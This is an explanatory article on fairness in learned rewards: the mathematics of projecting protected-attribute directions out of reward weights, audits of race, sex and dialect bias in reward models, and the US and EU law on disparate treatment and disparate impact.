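# Removing protected attributes from learned rewards by orthogonal projection, and the limits of this approach to fairness

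## Learned rewards, protected attributes and orthogonal projection

A learned reward is a scoring function that a computer infers from human choices, ratings or demonstrations and then tries to maximise. Engineers use learned rewards because most goals are hard to write down. A bank can supply thousands of past lending decisions more easily than it can state the rule behind them, and most people can pick the better of two chatbot answers without being able to define a good one. But past decisions also reflect prejudice. If loan officers gave lower scores to applicants of one race, a reward learned from their decisions will tend to do the same.

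One proposed way to remove a protected attribute from a learned reward is orthogonal projection, a standard operation in linear algebra. Many learned rewards are essentially vectors of weights, and projection moves such a vector to the nearest point that has no component along a chosen direction. If the direction represents race or sex, the new reward gives no weight to race or sex along that direction. Decisions may still differ by group, because other features can carry the same information. So far, researchers have tried projection on rewards mostly to reduce biases such as a preference for long answers. For race and sex, most of the evidence comes from related work on classifiers, internal representations and simulated lending.

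### Rewards in a sequence of decisions

A Markov decision process models a sequence of decisions using states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. *Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) builds one for a bank that either offers an applicant a loan or denies it. The state includes the applicant's credit record, which is two numbers, α and β, and the bank estimates the chance of repayment as α/(α + β). A repaid loan adds one to α, and a default adds one to β. A denial adds a smaller amount, τ, to β, because a refused applicant may turn to more expensive credit and end up poorer. An applicant with α = 3 and β = 1 starts at 0.75, rises to 0.8 after repaying and falls to 0.6 after defaulting. With τ = 0.5, a denial lowers the estimate to about 0.67, which makes another denial more likely.

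A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. The return is the total reward over the whole sequence, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ: R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on. If a bank makes loans of 1 with interest of 0.1, and γ = 0.9, two repaid loans followed by a default give a return of 0.1 + 0.09 − 0.81 = −0.62. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return. Reuel and Ma (2024) note in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* that most fairness research concerns one-off decisions, which don't affect later applicants.

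Wen and colleagues distinguish the bank's reward, which is expected profit minus a penalty for risk, from the applicant's, which is being offered a loan. Projection changes the decision-maker's reward, but fairness criteria mostly concern what applicants receive.

### Learning the reward from people

In the bank model the designers wrote the reward by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from demonstrations, such as an expert's past decisions, to a reward under which those decisions would have been the best ones. Plain imitation copies the actions and stops there; the inverse method, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, produces something that a system can go on to maximise. The usual form is linear:

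r(x) = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₖφₖ(x)

The feature vector φ(x) lists measurable facts about the case x, such as an applicant's income, debts and missed payments. The weight vector w holds one number for each feature, the amount by which the reward rises when that feature rises by one unit. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) repeats the reasons Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave in 2000 for using a linear reward, which are that it keeps the computation feasible and is generally sufficient because the features can capture any curvature. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a small example of the limits of linear rewards, with three options whose values on a single feature are 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them in increasing or decreasing order of that feature, but it cannot produce the other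 four orderings.

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) shows that when the reward is linear, a policy's expected return is w·μ(π), where μ(π), the policy's feature expectation, is the average discounted total of each feature it collects. This is useful because demonstrations never determine w uniquely. Many weight vectors explain the same behaviour, and w = 0 explains any behaviour because it makes every policy equally good. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes how Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng avoided this problem in 2004. They looked for a policy whose feature expectation is within a small distance ε of the expert's, without trying to find the true w. The two policies' returns then differ by at most ε for every w of length at most one.

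That guarantee applies to the expert's prejudices as well as the expert's skill. If one feature counts loans to members of a minority, a policy that matches a prejudiced loan officer's totals will lend to that minority about as rarely as the officer did, whichever weights explain the pattern.

The rewards that shape chatbots come mostly from pairwise choices. An annotator sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

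P(a preferred to b) = exp r(a) / (exp r(a) + exp r(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

When two options have equal rewards, each is chosen with probability 0.5. The option with the higher reward is chosen with probability 0.73 if it leads by 1 and 0.88 if it leads by 2. Training adjusts the reward to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With a linear reward, the difference in reward between options a and b is w·(φ(a) − φ(b)), so a comparison gives information only about features on which the options differ. Shi and Knox describe each choice as cutting the space of possible weight vectors in half along a plane through the origin and ruling out one side. The length of w doesn't affect how options are ranked, so only its direction matters for ranking.

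For language models, the scorer is usually a neural network called a reward model. A second round of training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Sun and van der Schaar describe how this training also penalises the language model for moving far from its starting point.

### Protected attributes, proxies and three criteria

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that law or ethics forbids using as a basis for decisions. A proxy is a permitted feature that correlates with a protected attribute and can stand in for it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) refers to "redundant encodings" and concludes that merely ignoring the protected attribute does not work. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from car insurance in which aggressive drivers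 have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will therefore overcharge members of that race, even if it never records race.

Ordinary fitting carries annotators' bias into the reward's weights. If annotators repeatedly reject the minority applicant when two applicants are financially identical, training gives minority membership a negative weight because this makes the annotators' choices more probable. If the data has no membership feature, part of that weight goes to a correlated feature such as postcode.

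*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to skewed sampling and uneven participation in surveys as well as prejudice among annotators, and traces all three through the reward model into the language model. It also separates sensitive attributes from "unrestricted" ones. For example, a tutoring chatbot may reasonably adapt its advice to a pupil's age, but not to the pupil's gender.

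For a single decision, such as one loan application, three criteria recur:

- Demographic parity requires the bank to accept the same share of applicants in every group.
- Equal opportunity requires the bank to accept the same share of the applicants who would repay in every group.
- Counterfactual fairness requires the decision about a person to be the same as it would have been had that person's protected attribute, and all that it causes, been different.

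Demographic parity, equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness can conflict even when a bank makes no mistakes. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay and 60 of 100 in another, and the bank accepts exactly those 140 people. It satisfies equal opportunity but fails demographic parity, because it accepts different percentages of the two groups. Hardt and colleagues count this against demographic parity, which would also let a bank choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other as long as the percentages matched. Kusner and colleagues would ask why the two groups repay at different rates. If prejudiced employers are part of the reason, the protected attribute is a cause of default, and even a perfect forecast of repayment fails counterfactual fairness.

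### The projection

Let the columns of a matrix B be the directions to remove, none of them a combination of the others. Their span is the protected subspace, and the projection is

P = I − B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and ᵀ marks a transpose. Applied to a weight vector w, the formula works from right to left. Bᵀw measures how far w points along each protected direction, (BᵀB)⁻¹ corrects for the lengths and overlaps of those directions, and B turns the result back into a vector, which the formula subtracts from w. As *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) puts it in matrix terms, P is symmetric and P² = P, so a second application changes nothing. The output is the closest vector to w in the space that remains.

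An example with two features shows how the projection works. Let φ₁ be an applicant's income and φ₂ be 1 for a minority applicant and 0 for anyone else. Average income is 3 in the majority and 2 in the minority, so the average feature vectors are (3, 0) and (2, 1). The learned weights are w = (3, −1), so the reward increases with income and is lower for minority applicants than for majority applicants with the same income.

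One option, coordinate deletion, removes the direction (0, 1) and so sets the weight on the protected attribute itself to zero. Another, mean-difference removal, removes the direction between the two group averages, here (2, 1) − (3, 0) = (−1, 1). Then BᵀB = 2, every entry of P is ½, and Pw = (1, 1).

| Reward | Weights | Average score, majority | Average score, minority | Effect of minority membership at equal income |
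|---|---|---|---|---|
| As learned | (3, −1) | 9 | 5 | −1 |
| Coordinate deletion | (3, 0) | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Mean-difference removal | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | +1 |

Coordinate deletion gives applicants with equal incomes equal scores, but it leaves a gap of 3 between the groups' average scores, which now comes entirely from income. Mean-difference removal closes the gap by giving minority applicants a bonus. Both rows use the same formula, so the moral and legal question is entirely about which B to choose. Equal average scores also do not guarantee demographic parity, because a bank accepts applicants above a cut-off, and two groups with the same average can have different shares above it.

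The answer also depends on the units. If income is recorded in half-units, every income figure doubles and the learned weights become (1.5, −1), with no change in anyone's score. The difference between the group averages becomes (−2, 1), and mean-difference removal returns (−0.1, −0.2). The groups' average rewards are equal again, but the new reward falls as income rises and ranks all applicants in the opposite order from (1, 1). *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) avoids this dependence on units by defining two rewards as orthogonal when their product averages zero over a reference population. The result then depends on the choice of population, and a policy trained on the new reward can shift that population.

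### Where the projection can act

The simplest place to apply the projection is the weight vector of a linear reward, where Pw replaces w. Because P is symmetric, (Pw)·φ(x) equals w·(Pφ(x)), so projecting the weights gives the same scores as projecting every feature vector.

In a reward model, the projection can act on the internal representation that the final scoring step takes as input. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) average this vector, h, over example answers with a given trait and over examples without it, then scale the difference between the two averages to length one to get a direction p. They replace h with h − α(p·h)p, where α sets the strength and equals 1 in nearly all their experiments. For several traits, they first make the directions perpendicular, so that BᵀB becomes the identity and the general formula reduces to a sum of such subtractions.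 This is mean-difference removal inside a network, and it needs no retraining. If the scoring step is linear, it has the same effect as projecting that step's weights. The traits they treated successfully were length, expressed uncertainty and position. They list fairness among the complex biases they expect to resist the removal of a single direction, but they did not test race or sex.

The projection can also act on the reward table. With finitely many states and actions, this table is a vector R with one value for each action in each state. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) write a policy's expected return as η·R, where η records the discounted frequency with which the policy takes each action in each state. They project R with the matrix I − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A, which is the formula above with B = Aᵀ, but they do so for a different purpose, to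 discard the parts of a reward that don't affect how policies rank.

To use the same step for fairness, one would pick a protected direction in the table. In the lending model, this could be a vector with 1 at every loan to a minority applicant, −1 at every loan to a majority applicant with the same credit record, and 0 elsewhere. After projection, the table's values for minority loans have the same total as those for the matching majority loans. Projection does not change the transition probabilities or the credit records with which each group starts.

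## Audits of systems that omit protected attributes, and what the law asks

An engineer can delete a lending reward's weight on minority membership because the data has a column for it. The reward models used to train chatbots have no such column because their input is text, which can reveal race or sex through an explicit statement, a name or a dialect. Since 2025, researchers have audited dozens of these models, usually by changing only one such cue in a text and comparing the scores.

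### Statements of race and sex

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, tested the public reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the person described is black or white, or female or male, and kept the pairs where this should not affect the answer. They then scored the same answer under both prompts. The answer scored higher when the person was white in 69.0% of race comparisons and when the person was male in 73.8% of gender comparisons, with an average gap of about 0.24 in each case. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer that scores 0.24 higher than another has a 56% chance of being preferred.

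The gap was larger for answers that a language model had written for the white or male prompt, so the ranking of answers also depends on who the prompt describes. This matters because training compares answers to the same prompt. If the gap were the same for every answer, such as 0.24 added to every score under the male prompt, it would not affect training.

Demir and colleagues then trained a small language model using this reward model. They started from a version fine-tuned on 10,000 conversations that never mention a person, and its answers hardly differed between groups. After 1,000 training steps on prompts for which neither race nor sex should have mattered, the answers were more helpful, but the differences between groups had grown, both in yes-or-no decisions such as loan approvals and in open-ended advice.

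Other training data can produce a gap in the opposite direction. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put statements such as "I am a woman" in front of the answer instead of in the prompt. They built reward models from seven language models, using Reddit posts, where upvotes stand in for preferences, and comparisons of machine-written answers released by the AI company Anthropic. One of these models, trained on a legal-advice forum, scored an answer with "I am a woman" above an identical answer without it in 98.8% of cases. It scored "I am a woman" above "I am a man" in 90.5% of cases, and "I am black" above "I am white" in 79.4%. Models trained on Anthropic's data tended to score "I am white" above "I am black".

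The statements could make a model prefer the worse answer. The legal-advice model normally agreed with the human choice 79% of the time, but agreement fell by 18 percentage points when only the worse answer began with "I am a woman". Real answers rarely begin this way, so these figures don't show how often ordinary training goes wrong.

### Dialect

Dialect can reveal a speaker's race even when the text doesn't state it. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They converted 1,843 items from RewardBench, a standard test, using rules that linguists had checked with speakers. In each item, a reward model must score the better of two answers higher. Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically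 significant for 12. One model scored a refusal higher when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but scored an answer containing a PIN higher when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 models also scored answers in mainstream English above the same answers converted to African American Language, with effect sizes between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. This held even when the question was in African American Language, so using these models to train a chatbot would push it to reply in mainstream English.

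The results were much less uniform on 2,365 pairs of texts, mostly tweets, that people had written in one dialect and rewritten in the other. Six models scored the mainstream text significantly higher, nine scored the African American text higher and two showed no significant difference. These pairs had no prompts, which makes them unusual input for a reward model. Speakers rated one of the two sets of rules used to produce the converted text only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so some of the large, consistent penalty on that text may be for sounding odd.

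Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in standard English and African American English, each time with the same correct answer. Eight of the ten showed a significant gap between the dialects, but no effect was larger than 0.25 standard deviations, and every model's preference changed direction with the type of problem. On average, algorithm problems scored higher in standard English, while logic and planning problems scored higher in African American English. A linear reward with one dialect feature gives that feature the same weight in every task, so it could not produce this reversal. Projecting out one dialect direction is therefore unlikely to eliminate the reversal.

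### Stereotypes, identity words and opinions

Audits of stereotypes show how an average can hide bias. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, audited 27 reward models and studied five in depth. One of their tests, StereoSet, offers a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of the same sentence. Converted from log-odds to percentages, the results for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model are:

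| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Stereotypical version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 64% |
| Profession | 827 | 58% |
| Race | 976 | 43% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% |
| All | 2,123 | 51% |

The overall figure looks neutral only because opposite results in different categories cancel out. The gender result was common in the audit, where 12 of the 16 models built specifically as reward models significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none favoured the reverse.

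Two tests of the same bias can also disagree. WinoGender's paired sentences mention an occupation and differ only in the pronoun. ArmoRM-8B, another of the five models, scored the female and male versions almost evenly, but on StereoSet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five, at 67%. The prompt's wording can also change the result. Skywork scored the male version higher in 73% of WinoGender pairs, but in 61% after Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to complete the text. A model could still fail one test after an engineer removes a gender direction estimated from the other.

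Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten reward models score every entry in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" References to groups such as Black people, Jews and homosexuals received systematically low scores. The researchers suspect this is a side effect of training against harmful text. If annotators reject hateful answers, and those answers often name these groups, the models can learn to score the names themselves low, even though the annotators were trying to protect the groups.

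Reward models for image generators have similar problems. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) compares scores for pictures that match the same prompt but show people of different races and genders. Prompts that named an occupation produced the strongest effects and made up about 27 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps.

A reward can also reflect a group's opinions without penalising anyone's identity. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with the survey answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models most closely matched the answers of Southerners and people with less formal education. Ranking the groups by how closely each model matched them gave a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Telling a model which group to represent barely improved the match. Most of the data dates from 2024, so the ranking may not hold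 for newer models.

### Finding the cause

Audits find gaps in scores more easily than they explain them. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared average scores for 2,000 research abstracts from each of eight academic disciplines, and found significant differences in all eight reward models tested. Disciplines are not protected groups, and the comparison assumes that abstracts in physics and economics are equally good answers to the prompt. If they aren't, the gap may reflect differences in the texts rather than how the model treats the group. Matched pairs avoid this problem, but they cannot show whether a bias came from the original language model, the annotators' choices or the training method.

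Comparing more models doesn't necessarily help, because many of them are related, and a pattern they share may have a single origin. Three of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied in depth started from Llama 3 or 3.1, and one of them, INF-ORM-70B, was trained on data derived from Skywork's preference data.

Kumar and colleagues tried to find the source of the preferences by testing the language models before and after reward training. Before training, the models' preferences differed. One strongly favoured "I am white" over "I am hispanic", for example, and another did the opposite. After training on the Reddit data, they all tended to favour "I am black" and "I am a woman", which suggests that the data was responsible. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had to ask the untrained models in words which answer was better, but could read a score from the trained ones.

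*BA-DPO* (2026) uses a cleaner design to study direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. The starting model signs its answers with names from each group equally often, so any later imbalance must come from preference training. Standard direct preference optimisation picked up the bias in every setting and model tested. The starting model can also matter. Elle found that a reward model built on a basic 8-billion-parameter Llama model favoured standard English, while one built on the instruction-tuned version favoured African American English.

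### A health-risk score with no race field

Reward models can still detect race in the text. The best-documented system with no race data at all is a commercial algorithm used in American hospitals to select patients for extra care, such as more time with nurses and easier access to appointments. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied it in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care over the following year from insurance records, including diagnoses, medications and past costs. Its developer had excluded race. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for this extra care.

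Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile, the Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and the white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, but Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had poorer access to care. Accurate cost predictions therefore understated their needs. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

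The researchers also trained new versions on the same hospital's data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the developer to combine predictions of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

The score was a forecast, not a reward learned from human choices, but it worked like a reward because the hospital gave places to the patients who scored highest. The problem came from the score's target, so changing the target worked better than coordinate deletion or mean-difference removal would have. Coordinate deletion would have done nothing, since the score already put no weight on race. Mean-difference removal would have equalised the two groups' average scores, but the Black patients were sicker on average, so equal averages would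 still have given them too little care.

### Deciding which features may count

Choosing a target or a protected direction means deciding which features may affect the outcome. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) put this question to the public in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. In a kidney exchange, patients with incompatible donors swap donors. Often several sets of swaps give the same number of transplants, and the researchers wanted to learn from people how to break the tie.

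The researchers first asked 100 people to name features that a kidney policy morally ought and ought not to consider. Age came up 80 times as acceptable and 10 times as unacceptable. Health-related behaviour and general health were the next most popular, and most people did not find race acceptable. The researchers then described eight imaginary patients by age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (rare or frequent) and other health problems (none, or skin cancer in remission). Another 289 people chose between the patients in all 28 possible pairs. The 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other health problems won 94.0% of comparisons, and the 70-year-old with the same drinking and health profile won 56.1%.

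Freedman and colleagues turned these choices into a weight for each type of patient and used the weights in a simulated exchange. The exact weights mattered little beyond how they ranked the patients, but that ranking had a large effect on patients who were hard to match because of their own and their donors' blood types.

Leaving race out of the descriptions stopped people from using it knowingly, but it did not make the weights independent of race. For example, skin cancer is far more common among white Americans than among Black Americans, so a penalty for it falls mainly on white patients, even if neither the respondents nor the researchers intended this.

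The public does not agree on a list of acceptable features either. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about similar choices, and the participants disagreed about which features were relevant and how much each should count. Ten used cut-offs or other non-linear rules, which a single weight on a feature cannot reproduce. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgments. Interviews like these do not produce the fixed list of directions to remove that a projection needs.

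### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Part of the list comes from the law, which names protected attributes. U.S. law also distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, for example by rejecting an applicant because she is a woman. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification.

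The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where an employer required diplomas and test scores unrelated to the jobs. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991. An employer can defend a rule as job-related and necessary for the business, but can still lose by refusing an equally effective alternative that does less harm. As a rough screen, federal hiring guidelines treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. The faultless bank described earlier, which accepts 80% of one group and 60% of the other, would fail this screen if it were hiring, because 60 is 75% of 80.

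Coordinate deletion mainly addresses disparate treatment and can leave a large difference in outcomes. Mean-difference removal can reduce that difference but may create disparate treatment, such as the bonus for minority applicants in the earlier lending example. For employment tests, the 1991 law forbids adjusting scores by race or sex. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because almost no Black candidates would have been promoted and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit.

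Federal enforcement of disparate-impact law has shrunk since April 2025, when President Trump directed agencies by executive order to give it low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workplace discrimination complaints, moved to close its pending disparate-impact cases by the end of September. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed dropping disparate impact from its lending rules, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations it funds. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, and some states have their own rules.

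EU law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums. Later that year, European Commission guidance allowed car insurers to keep using engine size because it is a risk factor in its own right, even though it is correlated with sex (men tend to drive more powerful cars).

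Checking for bias, or computing the average difference between two groups, usually requires data on who belongs to which group. EU privacy law restricts the use of data on race, religion, health and sexual orientation, though it treats sex and age as ordinary personal data. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring and hiring, use the restricted data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also limit access to the data, keep it from third parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems. It also proposed postponing the main high-risk obligations, originally due in August 2026, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit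 scoring and hiring.

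## What projection guarantees for a single decision

For a single decision, such as one loan application, algebra alone guarantees that the projected reward stays the same when an applicant's features move in a protected direction. Of all rewards with this property, the projected reward has the weights closest to the original ones. Projection does not guarantee equal acceptance rates, which depend on how each group's scores spread around the average, or counterfactual fairness, which depends on how group membership affects the other features.

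### Three facts about the projected reward

Each fact comes from the formula P = I − B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ, where the columns of B are the protected directions. The first, that projecting the weights gives the same scores as projecting the features, follows from the symmetry of P:

(Pw)·φ = wᵀPᵀφ = wᵀPφ = w·(Pφ)

This holds only if the reward is linear and the weights stay the same. Fitting new weights to the projected features can give a different reward.

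Multiplying P by B gives PB = B − B(BᵀB)⁻¹BᵀB = B − B = 0. Now let an applicant's features change from φ to φ + Bc, which is a move of any size inside the protected subspace. The new score is

(Pw)·(φ + Bc) = (Pw)·φ + w·(PBc) = (Pw)·φ

so the score does not change. The proof covers only moves inside the subspace. If B contains the direction for group membership and nothing else, a change of group that also changes the applicant's postcode can still change the score.

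To see that Pw is the nearest choice, call a weight vector v admissible if Bᵀv = 0, which means that it has no component along any protected direction. The difference between w and v splits into two parts:

w − v = (w − Pw) + (Pw − v)

The part w − Pw equals B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀw, so it lies in the protected subspace. The part Pw − v is admissible, so it is at right angles to that subspace. By Pythagoras' theorem,

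|w − v|² = |w − Pw|² + |Pw − v|²

Only |Pw − v|² depends on v, and it is zero only when v = Pw. Every other admissible vector is further from w.

### An example with postcode

Suppose a bank's reward uses three features. The repayment score q is unrelated to group membership, p is the applicant's postcode score, and z is 1 for minority applicants and −1 for majority applicants. On average, p is −0.8z, which is −0.8 for minority applicants and 0.8 for majority applicants. The learned weights on q, p and z are w = (2, 1, −1).

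The minority's average reward is 3.6 lower than the majority's. Postcode accounts for 1.6 of this and membership for 2. Coordinate deletion removes the direction (0, 0, 1). Mean-difference removal removes the difference between the group averages, d = (0, −1.6, 2). Since w·d = −3.6 and d·d = 6.56, the projected weights are w + (3.6/6.56)d, or about (2, 0.122, 0.098).

| Directions removed | Weights on q, p and z | Average gap, minority minus majority | Effect of minority membership at equal q and p |
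|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, −1) | −3.6 | −2 |
| Membership | (2, 1, 0) | −1.6 | 0 |
| Mean difference | (2, 0.122, 0.098) | 0 | +0.2 |
| Both | (2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

As in the earlier example with income, coordinate deletion leaves a gap through the other feature, and mean-difference removal closes it by giving minority applicants a bonus. Mean-difference removal also cuts the weight on postcode by 88%, which affects even comparisons between two majority applicants.

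Removing both directions closes the gap without a bonus, but it also discards postcode. In this example, once the weight on z is zero, the gap is −1.6 times the weight on p, so it closes only if that weight is zero too. The bank then loses any real information that postcode carries about repayment within each group, such as the risk of flooding.

Ignoring an attribute and equalising group averages are therefore different goals, much as avoiding disparate treatment differs from avoiding disparate impact. The same distinction arises in insurance. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) constructs a price that is free of proxy discrimination but fails all three of the most popular criteria for fairness between groups. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) separates a test for whether a rating factor acts as a proxy from a test for whether groups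 pay the same after allowing for permitted factors. The two tests can give conflicting results on the same data, so an insurer has to decide which one to aim for.

### What counts as nearest

The proof that Pw is nearest uses the sum of squared changes in the weights as its measure of distance. A weight's size depends on its feature's units, so mean-difference removal gave a different reward when the bank recorded income in half-units.

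One way to avoid this is to measure the change in applicants' scores instead of the change in weights. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Apart from any constant added to every score, the average squared change in score is (w − v)ᵀΣ(w − v). The weights that minimise it while closing the gap are

v = w − Σ⁻¹d (d·w)/(dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

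Because z is one of the features, Σ⁻¹d points along the z axis, so the formula changes only the weight on z. The result, (2, 1, 0.8), keeps the full weight on postcode and gives minority applicants a bonus of 1.6 to offset their lower postcode scores. Changing the features' units changes the weights but not anyone's score.

Suppose the two groups are equally large and postcode scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 within each. The average squared change in score is then 3.24 with the weights (2, 1, 0.8) and 3.52 with ordinary mean-difference removal. The weights (2, 1, 0.8) change scores less but use group membership more explicitly, with a bonus of 1.6 instead of 0.2. A bank worried about disparate treatment might therefore prefer mean-difference removal, even though it changes scores more.

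*LEACE* (2023) makes the same point about internal representations in neural networks. An oblique projection, which moves points at a slant, can erase an attribute while changing the data less than an orthogonal projection does. Earlier work had assumed that erasure called for an orthogonal projection because it finds the nearest point in a given subspace. But erasure only requires removing certain directions, and leaves open which subspace the points land in. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) uses this freedom to preserve the features' covariance with the target, such as repayment, while removing their covariance with the attribute. This can't work if the directions to keep and remove are the same.

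### Regressing the attribute out

Residualisation also gives the weights (2, 1, 0.8). This method regresses each feature on the attribute and keeps only the part the regression does not explain. In the example, the average postcode score is −0.8z, so the residual is p + 0.8z. Replacing p with this residual changes the reward from 2q + p to 2q + p + 0.8z.

*Learning Fair and Interpretable Representations via Linear Orthogonalization* (He, Burghardt and Lerman, 2019) does this by applying the same projection formula to columns of data. Each column holds one feature's values for every applicant, minus their average. Projecting it at right angles to the attribute's column gives the closest column with zero correlation with the attribute. On three datasets, the new features had an average correlation of at least 0.993 with the originals. A parameter, λ, restores a share of what the projection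 removed. With λ = 0.5, the reward 2q + p would have a gap of −0.8, compared with −1.6 without projection and 0 with full projection.

He et al. prove that linear regression on the residualised features gives those features the same coefficients as a regression that includes the attribute, whereas leaving the attribute out of a regression on the original features does not. Suppose the bank's past scores follow 2q + p − z exactly, with the same group sizes and spread as before. A regression on q, p and z recovers the weights (2, 1, −1), and deleting the last one leaves a gap of −1.6. A regression on q and p alone raises the weight on postcode from 1 to 1.8, because postcode also stands in for membership, and the gap becomes −2.88. An engineer who wants coordinate deletion to work should therefore include the attribute while learning the reward and delete its weight afterwards.

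The proof does not extend to logistic regression, where He and colleagues found only that the coefficients were similar. This limit applies to learned rewards because fitting a linear reward to pairwise choices under the Bradley-Terry model is a form of logistic regression.

Aliverti, Lum and colleagues (2018), in *Removing the influence of a group variable in high-dimensional predictive modelling*, adapt residualisation to data with very many features. They compress the features into fewer components, then remove the group variable from each. They prove that, of all compressed versions of the same size that are uncorrelated with the group, none is closer to the original data.

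In one application, Aliverti and colleagues predict re-arrest for more than 6,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. If Black defendants have higher recorded re-arrest rates because of biased policing, removing race corrects an error in the data. If the rates partly reflect conditions that lead to crime, such as poverty, predictions without race may underestimate the risk for some defendants. Aliverti and colleagues note that it is hard to know how much each explanation contributes. They add that a court might want race-independent predictions even with perfect data, to avoid widening racial disparities in imprisonment.

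Residualisation needs the attribute for every applicant, which a bank may not have or may not be allowed to use. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) estimates the attribute from other data and regresses the features on the estimate. The residuals are uncorrelated with the estimate but can still correlate with the attribute wherever the estimate is wrong.

### Equal averages and unequal decisions

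Suppose rewards are normally distributed in two groups, with an average of 0 in both but a standard deviation of 1 in one and 2 in the other. Reward is then uncorrelated with group. A bank that accepts everyone above 1 accepts 15.9% of the group with the smaller spread and 30.9% of the group with the larger one. With a cut-off of −1, it accepts 84.1% and 69.1%, so the group with the smaller spread now has the higher acceptance rate. The rates match only at a cut-off of 0.

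Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg found this problem in several published methods for training fair classifiers (*Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, 2020). These methods replace demographic parity with a simpler requirement that the average score, or something close to it, be the same in both groups. Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect whether this requirement is met, but it changes who passes the cut-off.

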